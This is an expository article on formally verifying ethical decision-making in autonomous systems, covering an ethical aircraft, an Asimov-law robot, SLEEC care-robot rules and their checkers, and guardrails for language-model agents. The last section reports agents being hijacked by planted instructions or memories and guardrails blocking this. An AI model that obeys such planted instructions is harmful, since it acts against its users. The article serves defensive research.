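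These four properties do not quite prove that the agent picks the best plan. Suppose turning left has failed and the agent chooses the emergency landing over the return to base. The landing is worse because it carries the same risk of hitting an aircraft plus two other risks. But the return to base also violates the most serious principle, so all four properties still hold. Dennis and colleagues note that further properties of the same kind can prove that the agent always chooses the most ethical option. They report this stronger result in the abstract of their 2016 paper.

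The 2013 system was a prototype. The researchers wrote the planner's answers by hand for each emergency and left open whether the method would work for larger problems.

### The consequence engine

Alan Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory had built a different kind of governor, called a consequence engine. It simulates each action open to a robot to predict what would happen to the robot and any people nearby, then selects an action based on those predictions. In the basic scenario, a person is walking towards a hole. The robot should normally avoid collisions, but it may get in the person's way to prevent a fall.

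Winfield's software was hard to verify because it combined several considerations into a single numerical score and was tightly integrated with the rest of the robot's code. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, therefore wrote a new version for AJPF. The new version first keeps only the actions with the least severe predicted outcomes for humans, then narrows these to the ones with the least severe outcomes for the robot. An ordinary selection rule then chooses among the remaining actions, for example by picking the one that brings the robot closest to its goal.

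The researchers tested the engine on its own with four abstract actions. Each action could have any combination of four outcomes: the human falls in the hole, the robot falls in the hole, the human has a collision, or the robot has a collision. That makes 16 yes-or-no facts and 65,536 combinations. AJPF checked them all, and the researchers proved that the engine selects an action that it predicts will leave a human in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. They also proved that it selects an action that puts the robot in the hole only if each alternative would do the same or would harm a human, by a fall or a collision.

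They also put the engine in a simulated world, a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle, two humans and a robot. They proved that the robot always reached its goal, but they could not prove that the humans always stayed out of the hole, because some fell in. They could prove only that if the robot believed a human was in danger and had a safe path to that human, it would never come to believe that the human had fallen in.

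The calculated probability that the second human would fall was about 72%. The robot could not detect that anyone was in danger until a human had moved, so it first went to the safe corner nearest its goal. By the time it could detect the danger, the hole was between it and the second human. The engine chose the best available action at each step, but it evaluated only one action ahead and had no way to avoid positions where the robot could not help.

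### The robot that obeys Asimov

The 2015 proofs applied to a rewritten engine, not to the code that had run on Winfield's robots. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues narrowed this gap in 2019 in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. They wrote the governor's decision module in a BDI library for Python, a language that many roboticists use, and built software to translate it into a form that AJPF could check. They also ran the governor on a humanoid robot in laboratory trials. They believed this was the first formally verified ethical robot.

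Its rules are Asimov's three laws. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other laws. Bremner and colleagues chose them because they are simple and well known.

The robot's ordinary controller proposes tasks, each a place to walk to. For each task, a simulator predicts how close the human and the robot would each come to danger, and how close the robot would get to the place it was told to go. If every task would leave the human too close to danger, the governor's planner adds three more that send the robot to points where it could intercept the human. The decision module then chooses among all the tasks.

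The robot compares tasks in pairs. Under each law, either one task is better or the two are equal. Two tasks count as equal if both meet a threshold the designers set. For example, the robot does not prefer one task to another because it keeps the human slightly further from a danger that is already far away. If the tasks are equal under the first law, the robot applies the second, and then the third. If they are still equal, it prefers the shorter walk when the human is close to danger, and otherwise the longer waiting time at the interception point.

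With three possible labels under each of three laws, two tasks have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. If the tasks are A and B, these are the cases in which A wins or they tie:

| First law | Second law | Third law | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A better | Any | Any | 9 | A |
| Equal | A better | Any | 3 | A |
| Equal | Equal | A better | 1 | A |
| Equal | Equal | Equal | 1 | Walking distance or waiting time decides |

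B wins in the other 13 cases, which mirror the first three rows.

The researchers proved one property for each law:

- If the robot chooses a task, then either that task keeps the human out of significant danger or the alternative would put the human in greater danger.
- If the chosen task leaves the robot further from the place a human sent it to, the alternative would put the human in more danger.
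- If the chosen task puts the robot in more danger, the alternative would either leave it much further from where it was sent or put the human in more danger.

The 27 cases show why these properties hold. In four of them, task A can win despite being worse under the third law, which covers the robot's own safety. A is better under the first law in three of those four, and in the other the tasks are equal under the first law and A is better under the second. In three cases, A can win despite being worse under the second law, and it is better under the first law in all three. It never wins when it is worse under the first law. Dennis and Fisher later summed up the result using the third law as their example: if the robot selects a task that violates it, every other available task violates the first or the second.

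A person could check 27 cases by hand, but AJPF also checks that the program behaves as the table requires. AJPF varied whether the human was close to danger, which task had the shorter walk and which had the longer wait, and it stepped through the program's reasoning, producing 1,192 states. Checking the three properties took 43, 48 and 52 seconds.

The formula for the first law also contains an error in the university repository's copy of the paper. It swaps the two tasks, so it requires the chosen task to be no better for the human than the alternative. AJPF would have rejected that formula, so the mistake is presumably only in the printed version. The paper's explanation in words gives the intended meaning.

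### A third task

Three tasks form three pairs, and each pair can be labelled in 27 ways, so there are 19,683 combinations of labels before the model checker varies anything else. The researchers stopped their first attempt to verify this case after a week.

Another check, that the robot would always eventually choose a task, failed quickly when AJPF returned a counterexample. Because the labels were random, they could rank the tasks in a circle, with the first better than the second, the second better than the third and the third better than the first. No task was then the best, so the program chose none.

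Real distances cannot form such a circle. The researchers therefore restricted AJPF to consistent labels, meaning that if one task is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first must be better than the third. With this assumption they proved that the robot always chooses a task and that the three properties hold. The search covered 1,708,076 states, about 1,400 times as many as for two tasks. Proving the property for the first law took 64 hours, the second nearly 73 and the third just over 76.

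Bremner and colleagues argue that checking three tasks is enough, because the planner adds three when the human is in danger. But in their trials the robot compared five tasks, three from the planner and two from the ordinary controller. The result probably extends to five, because the module compares tasks in pairs and there is always a best task if the labels are consistent. That argument relies on the structure of the program. AJPF did not check the five-task case, and at this rate of growth it could not have done so in a reasonable time.

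Much of the difficulty comes from the tool, AJPF. It is slow, as checkers that run real programs are, but here it ran a Java translation of the Python code, so the researchers did not get the usual benefit of checking the code that runs on the robot. A mistake in the translation could therefore make the proof inapplicable to the robot. The translation also treats the surrounding Python code as part of the outside world and restricts what programmers can write in the rules. The researchers recommended building a model checker that works on Python directly.

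### What the proofs take for granted

All these results assume that the labels on the plans are correct. AJPF checks every combination of labels, so the agent's reasoning is right whichever labels it receives. But the agent cannot detect a wrong label, so it would still land on the family in the long grass. In the Asimov robot, the labels come from a simulator, which assumes that the human walks in a straight line towards an object without knowing whether it is dangerous, and stops on coming within half a metre of the robot. A person who changed direction or pushed past the robot could make the labels wrong.

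Designers also make less visible ethical choices when they set the threshold at which a task is labelled safe enough for the human or for the robot. Bremner and colleagues point out that a high threshold for the robot's own danger would make it more likely to protect itself. The proof holds for any threshold, so it cannot show whether the designers picked a sensible one.

The agent also needs a complete list of options, because "the least bad plan available" is a weak guarantee if the planner has missed a better one. Bremner and colleagues accept that their planner's three interception points are unlikely to include the best solution, even in their simple test. A robot with a poor planner could satisfy the theorem every time and still let someone be harmed when a better planner would have prevented it.

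Four fixed cameras tracked reflective markers on the robots and objects 30 times a second, so the laboratory robot did not have to find people or hazards itself. An aircraft looking for a field would have much less reliable information. The agents also treat each belief as either true or false, so once an aircraft has recorded that a field is empty, it will make the same choice whether it was barely confident or almost certain. In 2013 Fisher, Dennis and Webster named uncertainty and probability as the main subject for future work. They wanted to prove that an agent never chooses an action that it believes is more likely to end badly than its alternatives.

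Engineers can check some assumptions while a system is running. Bremner and colleagues describe a method that turns the assumptions behind a proof into a monitor, a program that watches the deployed system and reacts if one of them is violated. This would at least reveal that the proof no longer applied. The method works only for assumptions that someone has written down and whose violation the sensors can detect.

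The researchers' main reply is the one mentioned earlier, that they verify what the agent tries to do and why, not what happens in the world. In *Verifying autonomous systems* they express the aim as

B(φ ⇒ ◊bad) ⇒ ¬Iφ,

where ◊ means "at some future time" and I means "the agent intends". If the agent believes that achieving φ will lead to something bad, it does not intend φ. The ethical aircraft needs a weaker version, because all its options may be bad, and it has to intend the least bad of them.

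They argue that this distinction matters to the public, who may regard a robot that knowingly causes harm as worse than one that makes a mistake. The distinction is also practical, because investigators can examine the agent's beliefs after an accident to find out which happened. They also point out that when regulators certify a conventional aircraft, they usually assume the pilot will try to keep it safe. Engineers can prove that a BDI agent will try to do the same.

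This is a good argument for including such proofs in the evidence for certification, which is all the researchers claim, but the proofs are not sufficient on their own. Regulators require pilots to pass eyesight tests and flying examinations, however good their intentions. Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept the need for an equivalent, and distinguish whether the system makes correct choices given its beliefs from whether those beliefs are accurate. Their method addresses the choices. For the aircraft, someone would still have to measure how often its cameras mistake an occupied field for an empty one.

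## Checking rules written with lawyers, ethicists and users

The researchers who verified the ethical aircraft and the Asimov robot chose the rules themselves. Radu Calinescu and Ana Cavalcanti of the University of York, Marsha Chechik of the University of Toronto, Lina Marsso of Polytechnique Montréal and Beverley Townsend of York Law School have lawyers, ethicists, engineers and users write the rules instead. These SLEEC rules are timed rules for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Software checks them for faults before anyone checks a machine against them. The resilience node of UKRI's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme helped pay for the work.

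Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe five stages:

1. Engineers list the agent's capabilities.
2. Stakeholders turn general principles into rules.
3. Software checks the rule set for faults, and the stakeholders repair them.
4. Engineers build the rules into the agent.
5. A model checker tests whether a model of the agent obeys the rules.

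Problems at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. If the team still can't complete a stage, it cancels the project. Calinescu and colleagues consider cancellation a good outcome because it prevents the use of a machine that could violate people's norms.

### From a principle to a rule

The main example is ALMI, a prototype care robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments who live at home. Potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped define its two tasks: helping someone cook a simple pasta dish, and calling emergency support after a fall or a fire.

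In the first stage, the engineers list what the robot can detect and do, as events and measures. An event happens at a particular moment. For example, MealTime occurs when a timer reaches the user's usual mealtime, and CallEmergencySupport occurs when the robot calls for help. A measure is a value the robot can look up at any time, such as userOccupied, which records whether the user is busy with something private. Event names start with a capital letter and measure names with a lowercase letter.

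Ethics already affects this list of capabilities. A camera that can spot a fall can also invade the user's privacy, so its use needs rules. Other capabilities are on the list because a rule depends on them. The robot can't respect a refusal of help unless it can recognise one, so the team added a measure called humanAssents.

A principle such as respect for autonomy is too abstract for a robot to follow, so in the second stage the stakeholders choose a concrete proxy for it. For autonomy they chose the user's assent, which the robot can detect by speech recognition, and they wrote a rule against calling for help without it. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) explains why this step is hard. Behaviour that people find obviously reasonable in a situation is very difficult to write as requirements, and a robot in the real world also affects people engineers are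 not used to considering, such as bystanders.

The stakeholders write the rules in a small formal language that resembles English. A rule has this form, with optional parts in brackets:

**when** event (**and** condition) **then** response (**within** time)

The event is the trigger and the condition is the guard. The response is an event that must happen or, after the word "not", must not happen. A rule can also have one or more defeaters:

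**unless** condition (**then** response (**within** time))

A rule can have defeaters, which are exceptions that apply when their conditions are true. A defeater's response replaces the original one, and a defeater without a response cancels the rule. When several defeaters apply, the last one takes priority. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a firefighting drone that must sound an alarm when its camera starts. If a person is nearby, the drone must go home instead, because a loud alarm close to someone is antisocial. But if the temperature is above 35 °C, the last defeater cancels the rule and the drone may film without doing either, since the heat suggests a fire, which matters more than a bystander's privacy.

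The language also has an "otherwise" clause that provides a fallback if a deadline passes. A ban must have a time limit, so that no rule disables a capability permanently.

These are three of ALMI's rules:

| Rule | When | Then | Within | Unless | Then instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | MealTime | InformUser | 10 minutes | userOccupied | RemindLater |
| R2 | SmokeDetectorAlarm | CallEmergencySupport | 2 minutes | – | – |
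| R3 | HumanOnFloor | CallEmergencySupport | 4 minutes | not humanAssents | no CallEmergencySupport for 4 minutes |

### A fire and a fall

Suppose the user falls and refuses help. R3 forbids the robot to call anyone for four minutes. One minute later the smoke alarm goes off, and R2 requires the robot to call by the third minute. The robot can't obey both rules, so they conflict.

If the alarm sounds *s* minutes after the fall, R2 requires a call between minute *s* and minute *s* + 2, and R3 forbids calls until minute 4. The robot cannot obey both rules if *s* + 2 ≤ 4, that is, if the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall. The rules also conflict if the alarm sounds first and the user falls before the robot has called, because the ban then lasts beyond R2's deadline.

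Calinescu and colleagues print the ban in R3 as four minutes but discuss it as three. They also write that the rules conflict if the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall. That window is too long for either figure, because the robot could sometimes wait for the ban to end and still call in time. The rules do conflict under both figures, but to different extents.

R3 also has a fault on its own. The measure humanAssents is either true or false, so the robot treats silence as a refusal. An unconscious person can't assent, so for four minutes R3 forbids the robot to call for help, and nothing requires it to call afterwards. The rules are consistent, but they stop the robot from doing one of its intended jobs. Calinescu and colleagues call a rule set like this over-restrictive.

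Their repaired rule, R3′, shortens the ban to one minute. It also adds a measure called userResponsive, which the robot could obtain by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a response. The ban now applies only if the user is responsive and does not assent.

| User on the floor | R3 | R3′ |
|---|---|---|
| Assents | Call within 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
| Responsive but refuses | No call for 4 minutes | No call for 1 minute |
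| Unresponsive | No call for 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |

R3′ removes the second fault if the robot can tell whether someone is responsive. It removes the conflict with R2 only if the fall comes before the alarm sounds. The ban then ends no more than a minute after the alarm, which leaves the robot at least another minute to call.

The rules can still conflict if the alarm comes first. If the robot has not called 90 seconds after the alarm, and the user then falls and refuses help, R2 requires a call within the next 30 seconds, but R3′ forbids one for the next 60. The same conflict arises whenever such a fall comes between one and two minutes after an unanswered alarm. Calling as soon as the alarm sounded would avoid the problem, but R2 allows the robot to wait. Shortening the ban further would reduce the dangerous period without removing it.

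A better repair would be to add another defeater that lifts the ban during a fire. Calinescu and colleagues mention such an exception when describing how engineers would implement R3′, but the printed rule doesn't contain it. The same description leaves out the condition that the user must be responsive, so an engineer who worked from it would again stop the robot from calling help for an unconscious person. These are small slips in an illustration, but they show how easily a rule's meaning can change between the formal version and the prose.

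### From the rules to the robot

In the fourth stage, engineers connect each name in the rules to something in the robot, such as a fall detector or a step in its control program. They train the robot on data that distinguish compliant from non-compliant behaviour, for example falls with and without the user's assent. They also install guardrails, which monitor events and block actions that the rules forbid. These are separate from the rest of the software, so engineers can update them without fully retraining the robot when the rules on consent change.

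In the fifth stage, verification, an engineer describes the robot's control software in RoboChart, a diagram language for robots, and a tool translates the diagram into a mathematical model. The design obeys a rule if the rule allows every sequence of events that the design can produce, ignoring events that the rule doesn't mention. This method checks a model of the design, whereas the AJPF proofs ran the agent's program. Other tools can then generate code from the verified model. The proof takes the values of the measures as given, so it doesn't show that the robot recognises a refusal correctly.

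Calinescu and colleagues illustrate this with a design in which engineers accidentally gave the robot's current task priority over an emergency. The tool checked the design against R3 and produced a counterexample. The robot has told the user that it is mealtime and is fetching ingredients when the user falls:

| Minutes after the fall | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The user falls |
| 3 | The robot abandons its errand |
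| 5 | The robot finds that the user assents and calls for help |

The call comes a minute too late. The design would also break R3′, which has the same four-minute deadline for a user who assents. If the robot had dropped its errand immediately and everything else had taken the same time, it would have called after two minutes. The engineers therefore have to change the design so that an errand can't delay the response to a fall.

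The remedy for a conflict between rules is sometimes less obvious. Getir Yaman and colleagues checked the rules for a robot that helps people dress. Under one rule, if the robot abandons a dressing attempt, it has two minutes to get the user's agreement to try again. If it doesn't get that agreement, it must call support, provided the user assents to the call. An engineer had also required that every call to support go through within one minute. The tool found a sequence in which the user falls and the robot then abandons the dressing. Under the tool's interpretation, the dressing rule forbids a call to support until the two minutes are up, so the robot misses the one-minute deadline.

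A domain expert agreed that one minute was too strict, and the team relaxed it. But the printed rule about falls also requires a call within one minute, so a slower robot could break that rule instead. If a fall ended the wait for a new dressing attempt, the user would get help sooner.

Verification also covers only rules about things the modelled machine can do. After repairing the rules, Getir Yaman and colleagues had nine for the firefighting drone and 16 for the dressing robot. They had encouraged the experts to imagine extra capabilities, so only two of the drone's rules and five of the robot's applied to the designs. Each design broke one of the rules that applied to it.

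### Two tools and two readings

SLEEC-TK finds conflicts between pairs of rules and checks designs. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and Burholt (2024), in *Toolkit for Specification, Validation and Verification*, describe it as an environment for both writing and checking rules. It translates each rule into a process in tock-CSP, a mathematical notation for systems that interact over time, where an event called "tock" marks one unit of time passing. To compare two rules, the tool runs their processes side by side and requires any event they share to happen in both at once. A model checker then searches for a point where no further event is possible or where only time can pass.

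For example, one rule requires the firefighting drone to go home within a minute if its battery is critical and the temperature is below 25 °C. Another forbids it from going home for five minutes after sounding its alarm. The model checker found a sequence in which the battery becomes critical at 20 °C and the alarm sounds 13 seconds later. The one-minute deadline then arrives after another 47 seconds, while the second rule still forbids the drone from going home.

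LEGOS-SLEEC examines the whole rule set together. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, translate the rules into logical formulas and use a satisfiability checker, a program that looks for a way to make all the formulas true at once. Here a solution is a timed sequence of events. If R is a rule set and L(R) contains every sequence that obeys all its rules, the main faults are:

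- **Conflict.** A rule conflicts with the others if it can apply in a situation where no rule has yet been broken but every possible continuation breaks one.
- **Redundancy.** A rule *r* is redundant if L(R without *r*) ⊆ L(R), which means that removing it allows nothing new.
- **Over-restrictiveness.** R is over-restrictive for a desirable behaviour *p* if L(R) ∩ L(*p*) = ∅, so that the system can't do *p* without breaking a rule.
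- **Insufficiency.** R is insufficient for an undesirable behaviour *c* if L(R) ∩ L(*c*) ≠ ∅, so that the system can do *c* while obeying every rule.

Some of these faults appear only when several rules combine. Suppose one rule requires a robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, unless the user is underdressed. A second rule, with the same exception, requires it to signal immediately that it will open them, and a third requires it to open them within 20 minutes of the signal. The second and third rules together make the first redundant, but neither does so alone, so checking the rules in pairs would miss the redundancy.

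Rules can also combine to become too restrictive in the same way. In another example from Feng and colleagues, a robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. It must therefore leave within 25 minutes of the fall, but the stakeholders want it to stay with the user for half an hour.

As an example of insufficiency, suppose one of ALMI's carers worries that a user might fall, refuse help and then lie on the floor for an hour without the robot asking again. R1, R2 and R3′ don't require the robot to ask again, so the checker would find a sequence in which it doesn't. The team could then add a rule, and perhaps a new capability.

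The experts who worked with Getir Yaman and colleagues found checking rules in pairs useful because dealing with problems across a large set of rules can be overwhelming. SLEEC-TK can also use the same notation to check the machine, which LEGOS-SLEEC does not do. LEGOS-SLEEC finds only some of the conflicts that arise in particular situations, so although the ones it reports are real, an empty report doesn't prove that there are none.

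LEGOS-SLEEC is faster in the published tests. It took less than a minute on a laptop to check each of nine sets of 15 to 39 rules. SLEEC-TK took up to 38 minutes on a large server for a set of at most 21 rules. Most of the difficulty comes from time. The measures can change at every tick, so a longer deadline adds many more states. When the researchers made the deadlines eight times as long, the redundancy check for the largest set did not finish within six hours.

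The tools also sometimes give the same rule different meanings. Two of the drone's rules require it to sound an alarm if its camera starts near a person. The first has no time limit, and the second adds "within 2 seconds". SLEEC-TK treats a missing limit as no deadline, so it reports the first rule as the weaker one, which the team can delete. In the definitions behind LEGOS-SLEEC, a missing limit means a limit of zero seconds, so the alarm must sound at once. This makes the first rule stricter and the second redundant.

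This is a problem for a language meant to be close to English, because a lawyer could approve a rule without realising that its meaning depends on which tool the engineers use. Experiments are needed to find out whether people without technical training can read the rules correctly.

Researchers are still adding to the tools. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) describes a language-model assistant that helps stakeholders understand and resolve problems that SLEEC-TK's method finds. *SLEECinFRET* (2026), by Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard at the Gran Sasso Science Institute in Italy, presents another tool for managing SLEEC requirements. *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (2026), by Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, is a tutorial on the process from elicitation to verification. Calinescu presented it at the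 Manchester workshop's tutorial day in November.

### Nine sets of rules

The largest test of LEGOS-SLEEC covered nine systems and 233 rules. Feng and colleagues paired one or two technical stakeholders with one to four non-technical ones for each system. The teams wrote the rules, reviewed them by hand and agreed on them before using the tool. These are the faults that the stakeholders accepted as genuine:

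| System | Rules | Conflicts | Redundancies | Over-restrictive | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI, the care robot | 39 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ASPEN, which treats tree pests and diseases | 15 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| AutoCar, for giving priority to emergency vehicles | 19 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| BSN, a health monitor | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| DressAssist, a dressing robot | 31 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| CSI-Cobot, a factory robot | 20 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
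| DAISY, for hospital emergency triage | 26 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| DPA, which checks data-processing agreements | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| SafeSCAD, which monitors drivers' attention | 28 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | **233** | **20** | **8** | **2** | **38** |

The total is 68 faults, but the paper's abstract gives 62 and its table of repairs adds up to 63. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) reports 40 for what appears to be the same study. The exact number is therefore uncertain, but on every count, careful people left dozens of faults after reviewing the rules by hand.

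The conflicts would have been hard to find without software, because each involved two or three rules and occurred only when two or three of the system's 20 to 33 measures had particular values. For each conflict, the tool printed a situation in which the rules conflict and highlighted the clauses responsible.

Insufficiency was by far the most common fault and occurred in every system, which is why 60% of the repairs added a rule and only 10% removed one. The tool also flagged six concerns that the stakeholders decided were not real problems, because their own descriptions of the unwanted behaviour had been too broad.

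The study is good evidence that the tool finds faults its users recognise, but weaker evidence of how many it misses, because nobody had a complete list of faults to compare with its results. The stakeholders were an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. All of them were also co-authors of the paper, although Feng and colleagues kept them separate from the people who developed the method. No one took part as a patient, carer or other user of the systems.

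### Partway to validation

A tool can find conflicts and redundancies from the rules alone, so a cruel set of rules could pass both checks. To find insufficiency or over-restrictiveness, it must compare the rules with the harms people want to prevent and the things they want the system to do. These last two checks are partly validation, because their results depend on what people want as well as on logic. They found 40 of the 68 faults.

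These checks can still only test the concerns and purposes that someone has listed. With an empty list, every consistent rule set passes. For R3, someone had to think of an unconscious user and state that the robot should call for help in that case. The checker also doesn't account for what the measures mean. Unless someone adds a constraint that an unconscious person can't assent, it can satisfy the requirement with an impossible case in which the user is unresponsive but assents.

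ALMI may be an example of this. In 2024, Feng and colleagues found none of its 39 rules over-restrictive, but in 2026 Calinescu and colleagues used rule R3 as an example of an over-restrictive rule. If R3 was already among the 39, the most likely explanation is that nobody had yet listed helping an unconscious user as one of the robot's purposes.

After a concern is listed, people still have to decide whether it is justified. The stakeholders discussed in detail whether it was bad for patients to be able to disconnect the sensors tracking their health. A doctor might consider this dangerous even if the patient considers it a right. The tool can show that the rules allow patients to disconnect the sensors, but not whether the rules should allow it.

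The rules also don't record the reasons behind them. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) criticises SLEEC methods for leaving stakeholders' intentions implicit, and proposes linking rules to explicit goals. To reduce the conflict with the smoke-alarm rule, R3′ cuts the time for which the robot respects a refusal from four minutes to one, even when there is no fire. After that minute, the robot is allowed to call for help against the user's wishes. If the team had recorded that the ban on calling was meant to protect the user's autonomy, a reviewer would be more likely to ask whether one minute was enough. The user's answer would matter most, but even agreement among everyone consulted would not prove the rule right.

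A team also cannot tell when its list of concerns is long enough. Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing's view that no set of rules can describe what a person should do in every conceivable situation. They call for better ways for stakeholders to negotiate their differences, and for formal criteria for deciding when to stop adding concerns.

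## Verification when the system has learned its behaviour

The aircraft's ethical policy and the care robot's SLEEC rules are text that people can read and a tool can analyse. A neural network contains no such text, because its behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are what the trainers want. A language model is a very large neural network that produces text, and a language-model agent uses one to choose actions such as running code, moving money or controlling a robot arm.

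In the earlier proofs, AJPF could cover all the aircraft's choices because the hand-written agent took in a handful of yes-or-no beliefs and compared its plans by a rule in its code. A language model accepts any text, so it has far too many possible inputs to enumerate. Its developers can instruct it never to harm anyone, but the instruction is just more input, and nothing guarantees that the model will follow it.

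Second, engineers could look up what the agent believed. Fisher and his co-authors aimed to prove that an agent never intends what it believes will end badly. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) consider similarly requiring that a chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. They point out that checking this would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from the network, which is difficult. Asking the model is a poor substitute, because a language model's written reasoning does not always show how it reached its answer, according to the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants.

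### Proofs about a network's outputs

Engineers can still prove some things about a network if they treat it as a formula. Suppose a tiny network helps the aircraft look for people in long grass. It receives the warmth of a patch, *x*, and of the grass around it, *y*, both between 0 and 1, and computes

c = max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x).

The aircraft treats the patch as possibly occupied if *c* is above 0.1. Suppose the sensor reports 0.6 for the patch and 0.2 for the grass, and each reading may be wrong by up to 0.1. Then *x* − *y* lies between 0.2 and 0.6, the second term is zero, and *c* is at least 0.2. This proves that the network flags the patch for every combination of errors within that range. There are infinitely many such combinations, so testing could not check them all.

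Larger ranges can make the calculated limit too high. If *x* and *y* can take any value from 0 to 1, each term can reach 1, and adding the two ranges gives an upper limit of 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two terms are never positive together. A tool can find this by treating *x* > *y* and *y* > *x* as separate cases, but a network with *n* such terms can have up to 2ⁿ cases, so tools have to trade precision against time.

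In a comment on Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, accepts that such methods suit simpler networks and are unlikely to be practical for transformers, the design behind current language models. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing Python programs, argues more bluntly in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small language model has a few billion weights, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Computers also round their arithmetic, so a proof that treats the weights as exact real numbers may not apply to the program that runs.

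Size is only part of the problem. On a hot afternoon a person may be exactly as warm as the grass, in which case *c* is zero and the network misses the person without violating any property the engineers proved. The engineers cannot fix this by specifying "flag every patch with a person in it", because *x* and *y* do not determine whether a person is there. As Dalrymple and colleagues explain, without a world model engineers can verify only how outputs relate to inputs, but people usually care about outcomes.

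### Checking the actions of a language model

Much recent work leaves the network unverified and constrains it with a governor. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for writing the governor's rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money, the software checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. Other responses are to stop the agent, carry out a prescribed action, or have the language model reconsider.

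AgentSpec enforces rules without proving anything about them. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, add a proof. A language model turns a request in ordinary English into a short Python program *p*, the policy, and a list of formal constraints. The system asks the user about ambiguities and tests the program. A verifier called Nagini then tries to prove

{C_pre} p {C_post},

which means that if the conditions C_pre hold when the policy starts, the conditions C_post hold when it finishes. If the proof fails, the language model revises the program or the constraints. The finished policy then vets each action before the agent takes it.

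| System | Task | Subject of the rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Running code | Security flaws, risky commands, biased code | Flagged 333 of 422 programs |
| AgentSpec | Household robot | Fire, shock, poisoning, spills, breakage | No hazardous tasks completed, against up to 79% in one category without rules |
| AgentSpec | Driving | Collisions and traffic law | Complied in all tested scenarios |
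| VeriGuard | Answering questions from hospital databases | Which staff may see which data | 100% of decisions correct |
| VeriGuard | Using websites | Which users may do what | 95–97% of decisions correct |
| VeriGuard | Office and other tasks under attack | Hijacking by planted instructions or memories | Successful attacks fell from 50–64% to zero |

These results are less conclusive than they look, because Wang and colleagues wrote their rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested. In the household trials, one rule stopped the robot from pouring water on an object unless it was on a list of things that may get wet, which protected the laptop but still let the robot water the houseplant. A hazard that nobody had described would be a harder test. The rules also reduced the robot's success on safe tasks from 59% to 54%.

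The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs, but the 422 include 58 in two categories where the agent ran code without writing the flaw it had been asked for. Without those, the rules flagged 91%, which matches the paper's claim of over 90%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless. The rules were weakest against code that leaks information through side effects such as timing, flagging only 3 of 25 programs.

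Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from a tenth of the code and household cases, then tested the rules on the rest. The rules caught 87% of the risky code. According to the abstract, they caught 71% of the household hazards, but a table in the paper gives 96%, which is the abstract's figure for the share of interventions that were justified. For driving, o1 wrote rules without examples, and these prevented violations in five of eight scenarios.

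It is unclear how much the proof contributed to VeriGuard's results. Miculicich and colleagues compared their system with a simpler one that asks a language model whether each action complies with the policy. The simpler system also stopped every attack, but its agents completed fewer of their legitimate tasks (40% against 63% with one model). When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before they added formal verification. The proof may still matter for inputs outside the benchmark, but the experiment could not measure that.

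Telling an agent that it had broken a rule stopped fewer attacks than blocking it. When VeriGuard only prompted the agent to make a new plan, about 12% of attacks still succeeded. Ending the whole task at the first violation stopped every attack, but the agents then completed no tasks.

VeriGuard's proof has the same gap as the proof about the aircraft. The policy needs inputs, such as a person's role and the data a question would reveal, and a language model supplies them from unstructured text. If the model misreads the question, a correct policy can approve a forbidden answer. A language model also writes the constraints, so Miculicich and colleagues say that the proof's soundness depends on users checking that the constraints match what they meant. When no user is available, the software chooses the most plausible interpretation itself, and nobody validates the specification.

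### The systems of 2026

Newer systems cover longer sequences of actions. *VIGIL* (2026) describes rules about the order and history of an agent's actions. A solver checks each decision against the whole run so far and identifies the events responsible for any violation. *Soteria* (2026) moves the check to before the agent uses any tool. A language model writes a plan with branches for different results, and a theorem prover compares the plan with the policy. The proof assumes that each tool behaves as described, and people still have to validate the formal specifications by hand.

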